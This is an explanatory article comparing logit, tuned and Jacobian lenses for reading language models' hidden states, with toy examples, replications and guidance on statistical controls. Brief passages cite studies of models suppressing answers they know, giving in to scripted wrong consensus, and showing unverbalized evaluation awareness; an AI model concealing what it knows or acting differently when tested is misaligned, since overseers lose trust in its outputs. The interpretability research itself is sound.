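The average over later positions lets the J-lens pick up words that the model may use later. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in a commentary on the paper that Anthropic invited, included in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" at the word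 "Jordan". The next word is "plays", so a lens that predicts the next token is unlikely to rank "basketball" highly there. But changing the hidden state at "Jordan" affects the model's output four words later, and the J-lens takes this effect into account.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over prompts to isolate a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word. In a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes that tendency with the particular way the prompt uses the direction. In their terms, a high-ranking word is one that the hidden state is disposed to make the model say, on average across contexts.

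Computing the matrices takes one backward pass (the procedure that calculates derivatives) per prompt for every entry of the hidden state. Each readout then takes only one extra matrix multiplication. On Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens outperformed the other two lenses with as few as ten prompts, and it improved modestly with up to 1,000. For this model, the researchers measured effects on the second-to-last layer's output because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

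### Three readouts of one hidden state

In the earlier toy model, the tuned lens and the J-lens can disagree even when both correct the coordinates perfectly. Suppose the state after layer 2 is (−3, 4), which is (4, 3) rotated by 90 degrees. On every prompt, layer 3 reverses the rotation, then adds (−2, 2). The final state is (2, 5), and the model answers Rome.

| Lens | Vector passed to the output step | Paris | Rome | the |
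|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (−3, 4) | 2% | 91% | 7% |
| Jacobian lens | (4, 3) | 63% | 36% | 1% |
| Tuned lens | (2, 5) | 17% | 82% | 1% |

The logit lens reads the turned state without undoing the turn, and agrees with the final answer only by accident. The J-lens undoes the turn but leaves out the added constant (−2, 2), because the derivative of a constant is zero. The tuned lens learns both the turn and the constant, since both help it match the output.

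The tuned lens correctly predicts Rome, and the J-lens correctly recovers the Paris reading that layer 3 is about to override. The tuned lens is therefore better for finding the model's answer early, but its readout would not show that Paris had ever been ahead.

### The comparison on known intermediate concepts

Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required the model to compute a known intermediate concept that was in neither the input nor the predicted output. Each concept was a single-token word, and the researchers chose in advance which position to check for it.

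They counted a concept as recovered at k if it appeared among the top k tokens at any layer. For example, if the best rank "Mars" reached at any layer was seventh, it would count at k = 10 but not at k = 5. Pass@k is the share of concepts recovered at k. To get a single score, they plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k, took the area under the curve and scaled it so that a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

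| Prompt set | Jacobian lens compared with logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions | Modestly better | Worse than both |
| Association | Modestly better | Recovered almost nothing |
| Multilingual | Substantially better | Worse than both |
| Order of operations | Substantially better | Worse than both |
| Poetry | Substantially better | Recovered almost nothing |
| Typos | Substantially better | Worse than both |

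The tuned lens did worst on the association prompts, where the next token at the chosen position was a full stop, and on the poetry prompts, where it was a line break. A lens trained to predict the next token will put punctuation or whitespace at the top in such places, whatever else the hidden state contains.

The scoring rule probably understates the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens. If a concept is still present in late layers, the logit lens gets full credit for finding it there, even if the J-lens found it much earlier. Nanda makes a similar point about a version of the J-lens that counts effects only at the current position. That version scored only slightly better than the logit lens, although the researchers judged its readouts clearer in the earlier layers. Nanda concludes that most of the J-lens's measured advantage comes from including later positions. If so, correcting the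 coordinates is only part of the reason the J-lens does better.

The test also made concepts easier to find with all three lenses, because their names were short and the testers knew which concepts to look for. An analyst who doesn't know the concept beforehand would have to notice it among the other top tokens. The J-lens's inventors designed the test and ran it on their own company's models, which makes outside replications more important.

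### What changes with depth

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses layer by layer. They measured how often two lenses had the same top token, how far apart their distributions were, and the cosine similarity between their vectors for the same token, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Barez and colleagues give the J-lens's most informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as roughly 38–92% of the model's depth. This matches the layer numbers in Gurnee and colleagues' paper, so the layer numbers below can be read as percentages of depth.

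From 0 to 33% of the model's depth, no two lenses agreed on their readouts. The J-lens's vectors there were nearly at right angles to those of the other two lenses. The logit lens and the tuned lens had very similar vectors (cosine similarity of about 0.9) but still produced different readouts.

Between about 38% and 58% of the way through the model, the cosine similarity between the J-lens's vectors and the logit lens's rose quickly from near 0 to about 0.7, but the two lenses rarely had the same top token. The J-lens is most useful in this range because it recovers intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly misses.

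Between about 62% and 92% of the way through the model's layers, the logit lens also found useful concepts, and its readouts became steadily more like those of the Jacobian lens. The tuned lens continued to differ from both. In the last few layers, all three converged on the model's next token.

For example, on one multi-hop prompt, the J-lens ranked "color" first in the earlier part of its useful range, then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" lower down in some of its readouts.

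The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the differences, and the other prompts they selected showed smaller and larger gaps. On a mental-arithmetic prompt, the J-lens and the logit lens both found the intermediate results "nine" and "seven", and the J-lens added only "arithmetic" and "math" in the layers below. On a protein sequence and on a face drawn with keyboard characters, the J-lens gave a coherent series of concepts, while the logit lens gave mostly noise. The researchers still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice, because it captures much of the same content in the layers where it works.

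### Why the tuned lens skips to the output

The tuned lens learns to turn early signs of an answer into a prediction of that answer. If some feature of a layer-38 state usually precedes "red" in the output, training rewards the lens for ranking "red" first, even if later layers still have to derive "red" from "Mars". The J-lens is not trained to make such predictions.

In the first third of the model, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output came from the constant b_l, a vector that is the same for every prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues removed b_l, the difference between the two lenses' readouts fell almost to zero, which means that the matrix A_l contributed almost nothing.

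If a hidden state contains little usable information about the next word, the best prediction is close to how often the model predicts each word in general. A fixed correction can move the readout towards those frequencies and greatly reduce the average error. But we learn nothing about a particular prompt from that improvement. If a tuned lens ranks a plausible word first at layer 10, the analyst should check whether it ranks the same word first on unrelated prompts.

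The results reverse when the test is predicting the model's output. The tuned lens did best at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens did worst, and through most of the network it was further from the final output than the uncorrected logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a feature of the J-lens, which is reasonable for their purposes. They also found that removing or swapping J-lens directions changed the model's answers more than removing or swapping the other lenses' directions. But their result means it would be wrong to describe a J-lens readout as what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. The tuned lens gives a much better estimate of the final output.

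### Replications outside Anthropic

Nanda's commentary includes a replication on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weights model. He and two colleagues used 25 prompts, reproduced several of the main findings, and found that the method needed little compute and was fairly easy to implement. They also tried it on the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with only four prompts, which took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. Those results seemed reasonable, though they checked them less thoroughly.

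Nanda regards the J-lens as an approximation that will miss some concepts and produce some false positives, and he wanted more data on how often it is wrong. He thinks it is clearly useful for suggesting what a model may be computing, but less useful for confirming it. Anthropic invited his review and gave him an advance draft. However, he works for a competitor and tested the method on a different company's model, so his results are meaningful outside support.

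In another open model, the two lenses mostly agreed. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of Minerva-7B, looked for prompts on which the true answer ranked in the top ten in the middle layers but the model suppressed it. It found 25 such prompts with the J-lens and 21 with the logit lens. The J-lens gave a clearer signal in the four cases that the logit lens missed, ranking the true answer 8th or 9th rather than between 17th and 21st. But a cut-off at 25 would have included all four with either lens, so whether an answer counted as present depended as much on the cut-off as on the lens.

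The strongest negative result is for the J-lens in GPT-2. The post that traced much of the logit lens's success at layer 0 to a token bias also compared how highly the logit lens and the J-lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Two checks found no coding error. The program reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity replaced J_l, and its derivatives agreed with a direct numerical check. Fitting the J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

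This test measures next-token prediction, and Anthropic's researchers also found the J-lens worse at this than the logit lens. The author's second test is stronger evidence against the J-lens because it measured how well the lenses predicted the tokens one to five positions further ahead, where the J-lens should benefit from including later positions. The logit lens again predicted better, and in GPT-2 medium its advantage was larger for more distant tokens than for the nearest one.

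The post tested how well the lenses predict the words that follow in a text, but not whether they reveal an unstated concept. The larger of its two models has only 355 million parameters, and the logit lens already works unusually well on GPT-2 models. The result therefore doesn't refute the findings on large models, but it shows that replacing the identity with an averaged Jacobian doesn't help for every model and use.

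### What the averaged Jacobian measures

The J-lens interprets a single hidden state using the average effect of hidden states across many prompts. Two theoretical papers examine when this should work.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compared the averaged Jacobian with a linear regression. The regression uses least squares to predict the average of the final states at the same and later positions from each hidden state at layer l. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution (a multidimensional bell curve), the regression's matrix exactly equals the averaged Jacobian.

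Whether the average derivative matches the least-squares slope depends on how the inputs are distributed. Suppose a layer turns a single number h into h³. If h follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 3. If h is always either −1 or 1, the derivative is still 3 at both points, but the line through (−1, −1) and (1, 1) has a slope of 1. The average derivative is then three times the slope that fits the data.

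Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that hidden states in transformers are far from Gaussian, because they contain a few entries many times larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues allow for this by separating the J-lens's error into a part that comes from the non-Gaussian distribution and a part that comes from the layers' non-linearity. In Qwen3-8B, both parts were larger in earlier layers. This supports the view that at least some of the J-lens's noise in early layers is a failure of the lens, but it doesn't establish that those layers contain concepts that could be identified with a better lens.

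Nanda attributes the J-lens's advantage over the tuned lens to its use of derivatives instead of regression. He argues that regression picks up whatever later layers are likely to compute from a concept, whereas a tiny change doesn't allow for that further computation and so reveals only what is already there. The theorem complicates this explanation, because under its assumptions the derivative and the regression slope are the same. The two lenses would still differ, because the J-lens drops the regression's constant and targets final states at later positions as well as the present one, while the tuned lens keeps a constant and targets only the present output. These differences may explain as much of the gap as the use of derivatives does.

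The average also gives some positions far more influence than others. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small minority of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a position with itself or a near neighbour. Others involved a few positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones. The lens recovered intermediate concepts significantly better when they fitted it on only the 10–20% of positions with the largest effects.

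Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from leaving out the first few tokens, or positions just before punctuation. In the GPT-2 post, excluding the first 32 positions improved the J-lens's average rank for the right token in early layers from 8,320 to 408, although it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer. The two results don't conflict, because they come from different filters tested on different models. Anyone fitting a J-lens to a new model should therefore test the choice of positions as well as the number of prompts.

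Ostrow and colleagues asked which directions in the hidden state remain strong after averaging. For a direction v, they split its strength in the averaged matrix into three factors:

‖J_l v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first, a(v), is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on later final states. The second, ρ_τ(v), is lag coherence, which is 1 if the effect points the same way at every later position and lower if its direction varies. A direction that represents a document's topic should have high lag coherence, and one that represents a word's grammatical type should have low lag coherence. The third, ρ_c(v), is context coherence, which measures how similar the effect of v is in different contexts. A prompt that begins "today is opposite day" would lower the context coherence of many directions by changing their effects.

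Because the formula averages over contexts, the J-lens can miss a direction that has strong effects. Suppose a change along some direction raises the score of "yes" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the J-lens misses it, even though the direction has a strong effect in every context. If a concept is missing from a J-lens readout, the model may still be using it in a way that depends on the context.

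The J-lens formula doesn't include variance, so a direction can matter in the J-lens even if it accounts for little of the variation in the hidden states. Ostrow and colleagues connect this with the Anthropic team's finding that J-lens content never made up more than 10% of the variance.

The researchers tested the theory on small two-layer transformers trained to track three hidden variables in an artificial sequence. They changed the task to alter one factor at a time and predicted the order in which the variables would appear in the averaged Jacobian. When they varied the size of the effect, their prediction was right in every training run. When they varied lag coherence, it was right in every run at one layer and in all but one at the other. The results for context coherence also followed the predicted order but were noisier. These experiments support the theory in models where the researchers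 knew and controlled the hidden variables. They don't show how much a large language model relies on directions that averaging removes.

The paper's only direct evidence from language models is a comparison of individual Jacobians with their average. In four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the researchers computed 768 individual Jacobians per model, each for the effect on the next position. They plotted the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, and the average was visibly different from the individual Jacobians. This is a reason to take the word "disposed" in Gurnee and colleagues' definition seriously. The J-lens shows what a hidden state would tend to make the model say across many contexts, but the model may process that state differently in the current prompt.

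### A check with Patchscopes

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, decodes a hidden state without a fixed correction. The analyst copies the state into a separate run of a model, with a prompt designed to make the model put the state's content into words. The model's remaining layers then decode the state.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used Patchscopes to check the logit lens. They were studying when models settle on an answer while writing out their reasoning, and they counted a model as settled when the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 30%. In the middle layers, the two methods agreed on 75.6% of reasoning steps. In essentially all the others, Patchscopes detected the answer and the logit lens didn't. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is a conservative measure, more likely to miss an answer than to show one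 that isn't there.

The results at the last layer suggest that drift isn't the whole explanation. There the two methods agreed on 74.7% of steps, the logit lens alone found the answer on only 1.5%, and Patchscopes alone found it on about 24%, nearly the same share as in the middle layers. Drift can't cause these disagreements, because at the last layer the logit lens gives the model's real output. They must arise because Patchscopes can find an answer that the model isn't about to say as its next token. The same could be true of many of the disagreements in the middle layers. The layers that decode the state can also do further computation, so Patchscopes may produce some answers itself.

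Li and colleagues also compared the logit lens with the tuned lens and got the same yes-or-no result from both on at least 99.2% of steps in four combinations of model and benchmark. This is evidence that drift had little effect on their measure. But both lenses estimate the next token, so both could have missed an answer that the model would use or state only later.

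## When is a weak signal more than chance?

Li and colleagues got stable results wherever they set their probability cut-off for a settled answer between 10% and 50%. Many claims about middle layers rely on much weaker signals, such as an answer at rank 80, or an accuracy of 28% where guessing would give 25%. To judge such a signal, we need to know how the analyst scored it, how many places they searched, and what the same search finds when no signal is present.

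### One readout, five scores

Suppose a model with GPT-2's vocabulary processes the prompt "The capital of Australia is", and each city name is a single token. At a middle layer, the logit lens gives probabilities of 0.020% for Canberra, 0.016% for Sydney, 0.010% for Melbourne and 0.008% for Perth. Canberra ranks 400th among all tokens.

| Score | Value for Canberra | Impression |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.020% | Almost nothing |
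| Rank in the vocabulary | 400th of 50,257 | In the top 1% |
| Logit difference from Sydney | +0.22 | Slight lead |
| First among the four cities | Yes | Full marks |
| In the top 10 | No | Absent |

Of these scores, probability makes weak signals in middle layers the hardest to see, because the whole vocabulary shares the total. The average token gets 0.002%. Canberra gets ten times that, but it would still look like zero on a graph that runs from 0 to 100%. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model not to use a word can backfire, plots the unwanted word's probability across 28 layers. Every curve stays near zero up to layer 21, and the paper concludes that the model has not yet activated the word. The plot isn't enough to establish this, because a rise from 0.001% to 0.1% could lift a word past thousands of others and still be invisible.

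It is much easier to score well on accuracy among fixed options. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranks the four option tokens of each question against one another and counts how often the correct one comes first. If the correct option led on every question as narrowly as Canberra did, accuracy would be 100% even if its probability never rose above 0.02%. A lead that consistent would be real information, but a layer that contains nothing relevant would still score about 25%, because one of the four options must always come first.

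The logit difference also leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, but it measures the size of the lead (here the natural logarithm of 0.020/0.016), so a few questions with large leads can dominate its average. Top-k at any layer, the rule in the J-lens comparison, has a different weakness because checking more layers can raise the score but never lower it.

*Silent Dissent* shows how much the cut-off can matter in practice. Its questions have an unstated intermediate concept. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands has to work out Spain. Scripted agents then unanimously give a wrong answer, and in some runs the model gives in. The researchers look for Spain in the J-lens readout at the position where the model begins its answer. Their score is the share of readouts with the right concept in the top k, minus the share with a control concept,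 such as another country, in the top k. These are the scores for runs in which the model gave in:

| Cut-off | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-E4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Top 100 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Top 500 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Only one of the four models shows any trace of the concept in the top 10 tokens, but all four do in the top 500. Qwen3.5-4B's score drops when the cutoff rises from 100 to 500 because the control concept also starts to qualify. The researchers had planned to use a cutoff of 10, but no layer passed on their development questions, so they switched to 100 before running any test questions.

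The researchers also compared ranks directly, without the top-100 cut-off. The J-lens ranked the right concept above the control in all four models, by a factor of about 3 to 25. But its advantage over the logit lens disappeared in Qwen3.6-27B and reversed slightly in Gemma. In those two models, the logit lens also ranked the right concept above the control, but mostly outside the top 100. The finding that only the J-lens detected the right concept therefore depended partly on the cut-off.

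### The best of 32 layers

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 four-option questions and a lens that contains no information about the answers. At any one layer, the expected accuracy is 25%, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the analyst had picked one layer in advance, its accuracy would exceed 27.3% by chance only 5% of the time.

Now suppose the analyst reads all 32 layers and reports the highest score. If the layers were independent and their scores reflected only chance, the highest would typically lie about 2.07 standard errors above the mean, at a score of 27.8%. That score would pass the test for a single layer. At least one layer would pass in about 81% of such studies. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the analyst would need a threshold of about 29.0%.

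Real layers are not independent, because each one adds a small update to the state it receives. If a layer happens to favour the right option on a question, the next layer will probably favour it too. Searching 32 layers therefore gives fewer than 32 independent chances of a good result by luck.

| Relation between the 32 layers | Average best accuracy from noise | Threshold for 5% false alarms |
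|---|---|---|
| All identical | 25.0% | 27.3% |
| Eight groups of four identical layers | 26.9% | 28.4% |
| All independent | 27.8% | 29.0% |

If the best layer scored 28.5%, the result would be significant in the middle row but not in the bottom one. Nobody knows in advance which row a real model resembles, but a permutation test can find the right threshold anyway.

The analyst keeps the lens's choices fixed and shuffles the answer key, so that each question gets the correct letter of some other question. They score all 32 layers against this shuffled key and record the best accuracy. Doing this with 999 different shuffles gives 999 best accuracies for choices unrelated to the answers, and the 95th percentile of these is the threshold. Because every layer is scored against the same shuffled key, layers that make similar choices still get similar scores. A separate shuffle for each layer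 would remove that similarity and set the threshold too high.

The p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles and b is the number that match or beat the real result. If 12 of 999 shuffles do so, p is 0.013. Using few shuffles limits how small p can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how a model's unembedding matrix develops during training, used 20 per comparison in one analysis and notes that p then can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048.

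In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested whether chance could explain how well a direction in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-1.5B separates true statements from false ones. Separation was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Vicidomini swapped "true" and "false" at random within each of 45 pairs of statements and repeated the whole search over 29 layers. Across these shuffles, the best layer's AUC averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of cases, so a result of 0.63 from the same search would have been unremarkable. With the real labels, the AUC was 0.938, far above that 5% threshold.

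Larger searches need higher thresholds, because the best of many candidates can score well by chance. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, searched Mistral-7B for places where the distances between demographic groups match how differently those groups answer real surveys. The candidates included 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention parts of the layers. With shuffled group labels, the 95th percentile of the best head's correlation was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group. So a correlation of 0.4, which many readers would take as a clear finding, could be due to chance here.

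A layer that scores below the threshold may still be more accurate than chance. If its true accuracy is 27%, an analyst who chose that layer in advance would need about 2,950 questions to have an 80% probability of detecting the difference from 25%. With 1,000 questions, the analyst would miss it more than half the time.

### Searching everywhere for a word

Four-option tests at least fix the question and the possible answers. In an open search, an analyst looks through a grid of tokens for anything that seems meaningful. If the grid shows the top 10 tokens at each of 20 positions in each of 32 layers, there are 10 × 20 × 32 = 6,400 places for a word to appear.

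If each cell held ten tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary, a given word would appear in the grid about 12% of the time. An analyst who would accept any of 20 related words, such as "lie", "hide", "trick" and "secret", would find at least one about 92% of the time. In real readouts, neighbouring cells often repeat the same tokens, so there are fewer than 6,400 separate chances, but words that fit the prompt's topic appear much more often than random ones. These effects push the probability in opposite directions, so the calculation can't replace a measurement. The analyst has to run the same search for comparable words that should not be there, or on prompts where the concept plays no part.

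Choosing which words to score is part of the search. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens readouts to predict when a model would output a certain marker. At the same position, a score based on an extended word list had a median AUC of 0.717 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.531 for a score based on a list from Anthropic. The extended list's AUC ranged from 0.516, near chance, on one benchmark to 0.821 on another. An analyst who tries several lists and reports the best should repeat that selection in every shuffle, as with the choice of layer.

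### What each control excludes

Choosing the layer on one set of questions and testing it on another removes the advantage of picking the luckiest layer. If the analyst in the example selects a layer on 500 questions and tests it on the other 500, the expected score from noise is 25% again. Testing on fewer questions raises the standard error to 1.9 points, which puts the threshold at 28.2%. In Robbani's study, the best head for groups defined by age and party scored 0.74, but heads chosen on separate data scored 0.59–0.63. For groups defined by race and religion, scores dropped from 0.45 to 0.21–0.32.

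The development and test sets must not share facts, or the same lucky coincidence can appear in both. *Silent Dissent* therefore split its questions by intermediate concept, so that no country or city appeared in both sets. Separating the questions doesn't correct for a layer-selection rule that favours one result. For Qwen3.6-27B, the paper's first rule selected only layer 62 of 64, where the two lenses read the concept about equally well. A second rule required the J-lens to beat the logit lens on the development questions, and it selected layers 52–55. On the test questions, the J-lens scored 0.22 at those layers and the logit lens scored 0.00. As the paper points out, this shows that a known advantage persists when the model gives in, which is a weaker finding than discovering a new advantage.

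Comparing against shuffled answers rules out luck in the search, and also any success that comes from a fixed preference. Suppose A is the correct letter on 300 of the 1,000 questions and a layer always ranks A first. It scores 30%, which passes even the strictest threshold in the earlier table. But the shuffled key still contains 300 As, so the layer also scores 30% on every shuffle, and its real score is no better than its shuffled ones. The constant-option baseline, which is the score from always choosing the most common letter, checks for this directly and is the simplest protection against the token biases of early layers. The lens has to beat that baseline, not 25%.

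Neither check excludes a vague association with the topic. A layer might contain only the information that a question concerns Australia and a city, which would be enough to choose Canberra over Oslo, "Tuesday" and "copper". Wrong answers of the same type, such as Sydney and Perth, rule this out. Ideally, they should also match the right answer in properties unrelated to meaning. *Learning to Read Out* matched its control tokens on frequency, length in characters, whether they begin with a space, and the length of their unembedding vectors. Vector length matters for a lens because a longer vector gives larger dot products, whatever the hidden state contains.

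Running the same test on a model that never learned the fact shows how much an analyst could infer from the prompt alone. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained a probe on the hidden states of a 70-billion-parameter model to identify prompts that made its responses derail. The probe's balanced accuracy peaked at 0.866. An identical probe on a 1-billion-parameter model, which had never produced those responses, reached 0.72 because those prompts were more ambiguous and the small model's hidden states reflected that too. Most of the improvement over the guessing rate of 0.5 was therefore possible without the behaviour. The paper notes that the remaining difference may also partly reflect the larger model's more detailed representation of the same prompts.

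Two versions of one model make a fairer comparison than a large model and a small one. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used the J-lens to look for internal signs that a model treated a statement as false. In the original model, these signs were well above a baseline with no stated fact. They were absent in a model trained on the false fact, but present when the same model was given a false fact it hadn't been trained on. General effects of the extra training can't explain that difference. This kind of comparison matters most for unlearned models, where the claim is that a particular fact has survived.

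### Words that appear because the prompt mentions them

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether models can hold a concept in mind on request. The model copies an unrelated sentence while the prompt tells it, for example, to concentrate on citrus fruits. The researchers counted a success if the target concept ranked first in the J-lens readout at any layer and any position of the copied text. The target almost never ranked first when the prompt neither gave such an instruction nor mentioned the concept, so the number of layers and positions searched can't explain the successes.

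In an appendix, the researchers varied the prompt. On two of the three tasks, one about members of a category and one about arithmetic, naming the target without any instruction was enough to put it first in the readout on most trials. Telling the model to concentrate on the target added only a little. When the model was told not to think about the target, it appeared in the readout about as often as when the prompt only named it. When the model was told that the target was irrelevant, it appeared much less often than that, in every model tested. The third task, silently tracking the width of a line of text, didn't follow this pattern, perhaps because it is harder to do and to describe.

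If a prompt names a concept, finding that concept in the readout is weak evidence that the model is reasoning about it, planning around it or obeying an instruction. The analyst needs to compare the readout with one from a second prompt that names the concept in the same way but gives the model no reason to use it. Multiple-choice prompts name every option, so finding the right answer in the readout shows little, and only its lead over the other options counts as evidence.

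The effect varies in size between studies. In one control condition in *Silent Dissent*, a scripted agent reported that "some say" a wrong intermediate concept was correct, while everyone agreed on the right answer. The wrong concept scored only 0.18, 0.06 and 0.01 in the Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma models. *Silent Dissent* read one position and averaged over fixed layers, while the other study accepted a hit anywhere in the copied text. This difference in method probably explains part of the gap, though the models and tasks also differ. Each study therefore needs its own mention baseline.

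### Control tasks, from probes to lenses

Research on linear probes faced a similar problem earlier, because a probe can score well on grammar by memorising which words are usually nouns. To measure this memorising, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word a random label from the 45 grammatical tags used in the real task. For example, "cat" might always get the tag for a past-tense verb. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

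They tested probes on ELMo, a language model that predates GPT-2:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the MLP could learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo represents. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from easier access to each word's identity.

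One weakness of control tasks is that success on random labels may not come entirely from the probe, as *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues. A random tag depends only on which word is present, so a hidden state that records the word already supplies half of what the task requires. The paper tested a method that extracts labels by prompting a model. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

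A probe can fit noise in its answer key, but this is mostly not a concern for a lens, because researchers don fit it to an answer key and it would score at chance on a random one. However, the analyst still chooses the layer, position, cut-off, word list and prompt format, often after seeing results, and each choice can fit noise as a probe's weights can. There are far fewer of these choices than weights in a probe, but a few are enough to produce a false effect of three percentage points. Shuffling the answers and making every choice again serves as a control task for a lens.

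*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer elsewhere. States from early positions worked more often than states from late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. An analyst using a lens can likewise shuffle answers only within a subject or question format, to test whether the lens results reflect more than the subject or format.

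Lens studies have so far adopted these ideas unevenly. *DANGERLENS* (2026), which uses the J-lens to look for dangerous content in safety-trained models, cites Hewitt and Liang in support of its checks. Those checks swap the lens, for example for the logit lens or a J-lens fitted on other text, but keep the labels the same. They can show that a finding doesn't depend on one lens, but a word list that matches almost anything could pass them all. *Silent Dissent* goes further by fixing layers in advance and using control concepts of the same type and a mention baseline, but its main tests include neither shuffled answers nor a model that never learned the facts. No lens study from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine all of these controls. Saving compute is a poor reason to leave out the shuffle, since it reuses the readouts the analyst already has and needs no further runs of the model.

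## Does the model use what the lens displays?

If an answer's score in a middle layer is higher than a shuffled baseline, the hidden state contains information about that answer, but the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by changing the hidden state partway through a run and checking whether the output changes.

### Information that is present and information that matters

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a tiny network that takes a number x and computes three hidden values: h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x. Its output is 2 × h2 + h3, which always equals x.

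| Hidden value | Can we decode x from it? | Can changing it affect the output? | Does the normal output depend on x being there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Yes | No | No |
| h2 | No | Yes | No |
| h3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A probe could read x perfectly from h1, but h1 has no effect on the output. Raising h2 from 0 to 1 would add 2 to the output, but h2 is 0 for every input, so it contains no information about x. Only h3 both contains x and passes it to the output. Setting h3 to zero makes the output zero for every input. With a lens or a probe, we can answer only the question in the table's first column.

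Language models hold a lot of information that, like h1, the current answer doesn't need. The image experiment by Fedzechkina and colleagues, in which probes recovered background details from the hidden states, also tested much smaller sets of numbers, including the tuned lens's scores for just "Yes" and "No" at every layer. These scores kept much of the information about the scene, including details that the question hadn't mentioned.

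The researchers then ran the same probes on the model's highest final logits, without any lens. The top two, for "Yes" and "No", mainly reflected things that could change the answer, such as noise added to the image. With more logits, the probes could also reliably recover the material and size of a sphere when the question was only whether the image contained a blue one. The models in this experiment always chose the highest-scoring token, so as long as "Yes" or "No" came first, the lower scores had no effect on the one-word answer. The sphere's material and size might help with a follow-up question, so it isn't surprising that models retain them. But the fact that a probe can decode information doesn't show that the model uses it to answer, even at the last step before the answer.

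### Ablation, patching and swapping

Ablation removes a direction from the hidden state. For a direction v, the new state is:

h′ = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

The dot product of h′ with v is zero, so nothing along v remains. In the toy model from the start, the state after layer 2 was (4, 3), and the readout ranked Paris first. Removing the Paris direction leaves (0, 3). Layer 3 then adds (−2, 2) as before, and the final state is (−2, 5). The model still answers Rome, with a probability of 94% instead of 82%. The Paris direction affects the probabilities, but the model's answer doesn't depend on it.

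One drawback of ablation is that it can produce states that never occur in normal text. Activation patching avoids this by taking the new values from a real run. Makelov and colleagues illustrate it with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the values of one component, such as the hidden state after a certain layer.
2. Start a second run on "The Colosseum is in", which the model would normally complete with "Rome".
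3. In the second run, replace that component's values with the saved ones and let the remaining layers finish.

If the model now outputs "Paris", the component probably helps recall where a landmark is. However, patching a whole hidden state transfers everything that differs between the two prompts, so it can't show which concept changed the output.

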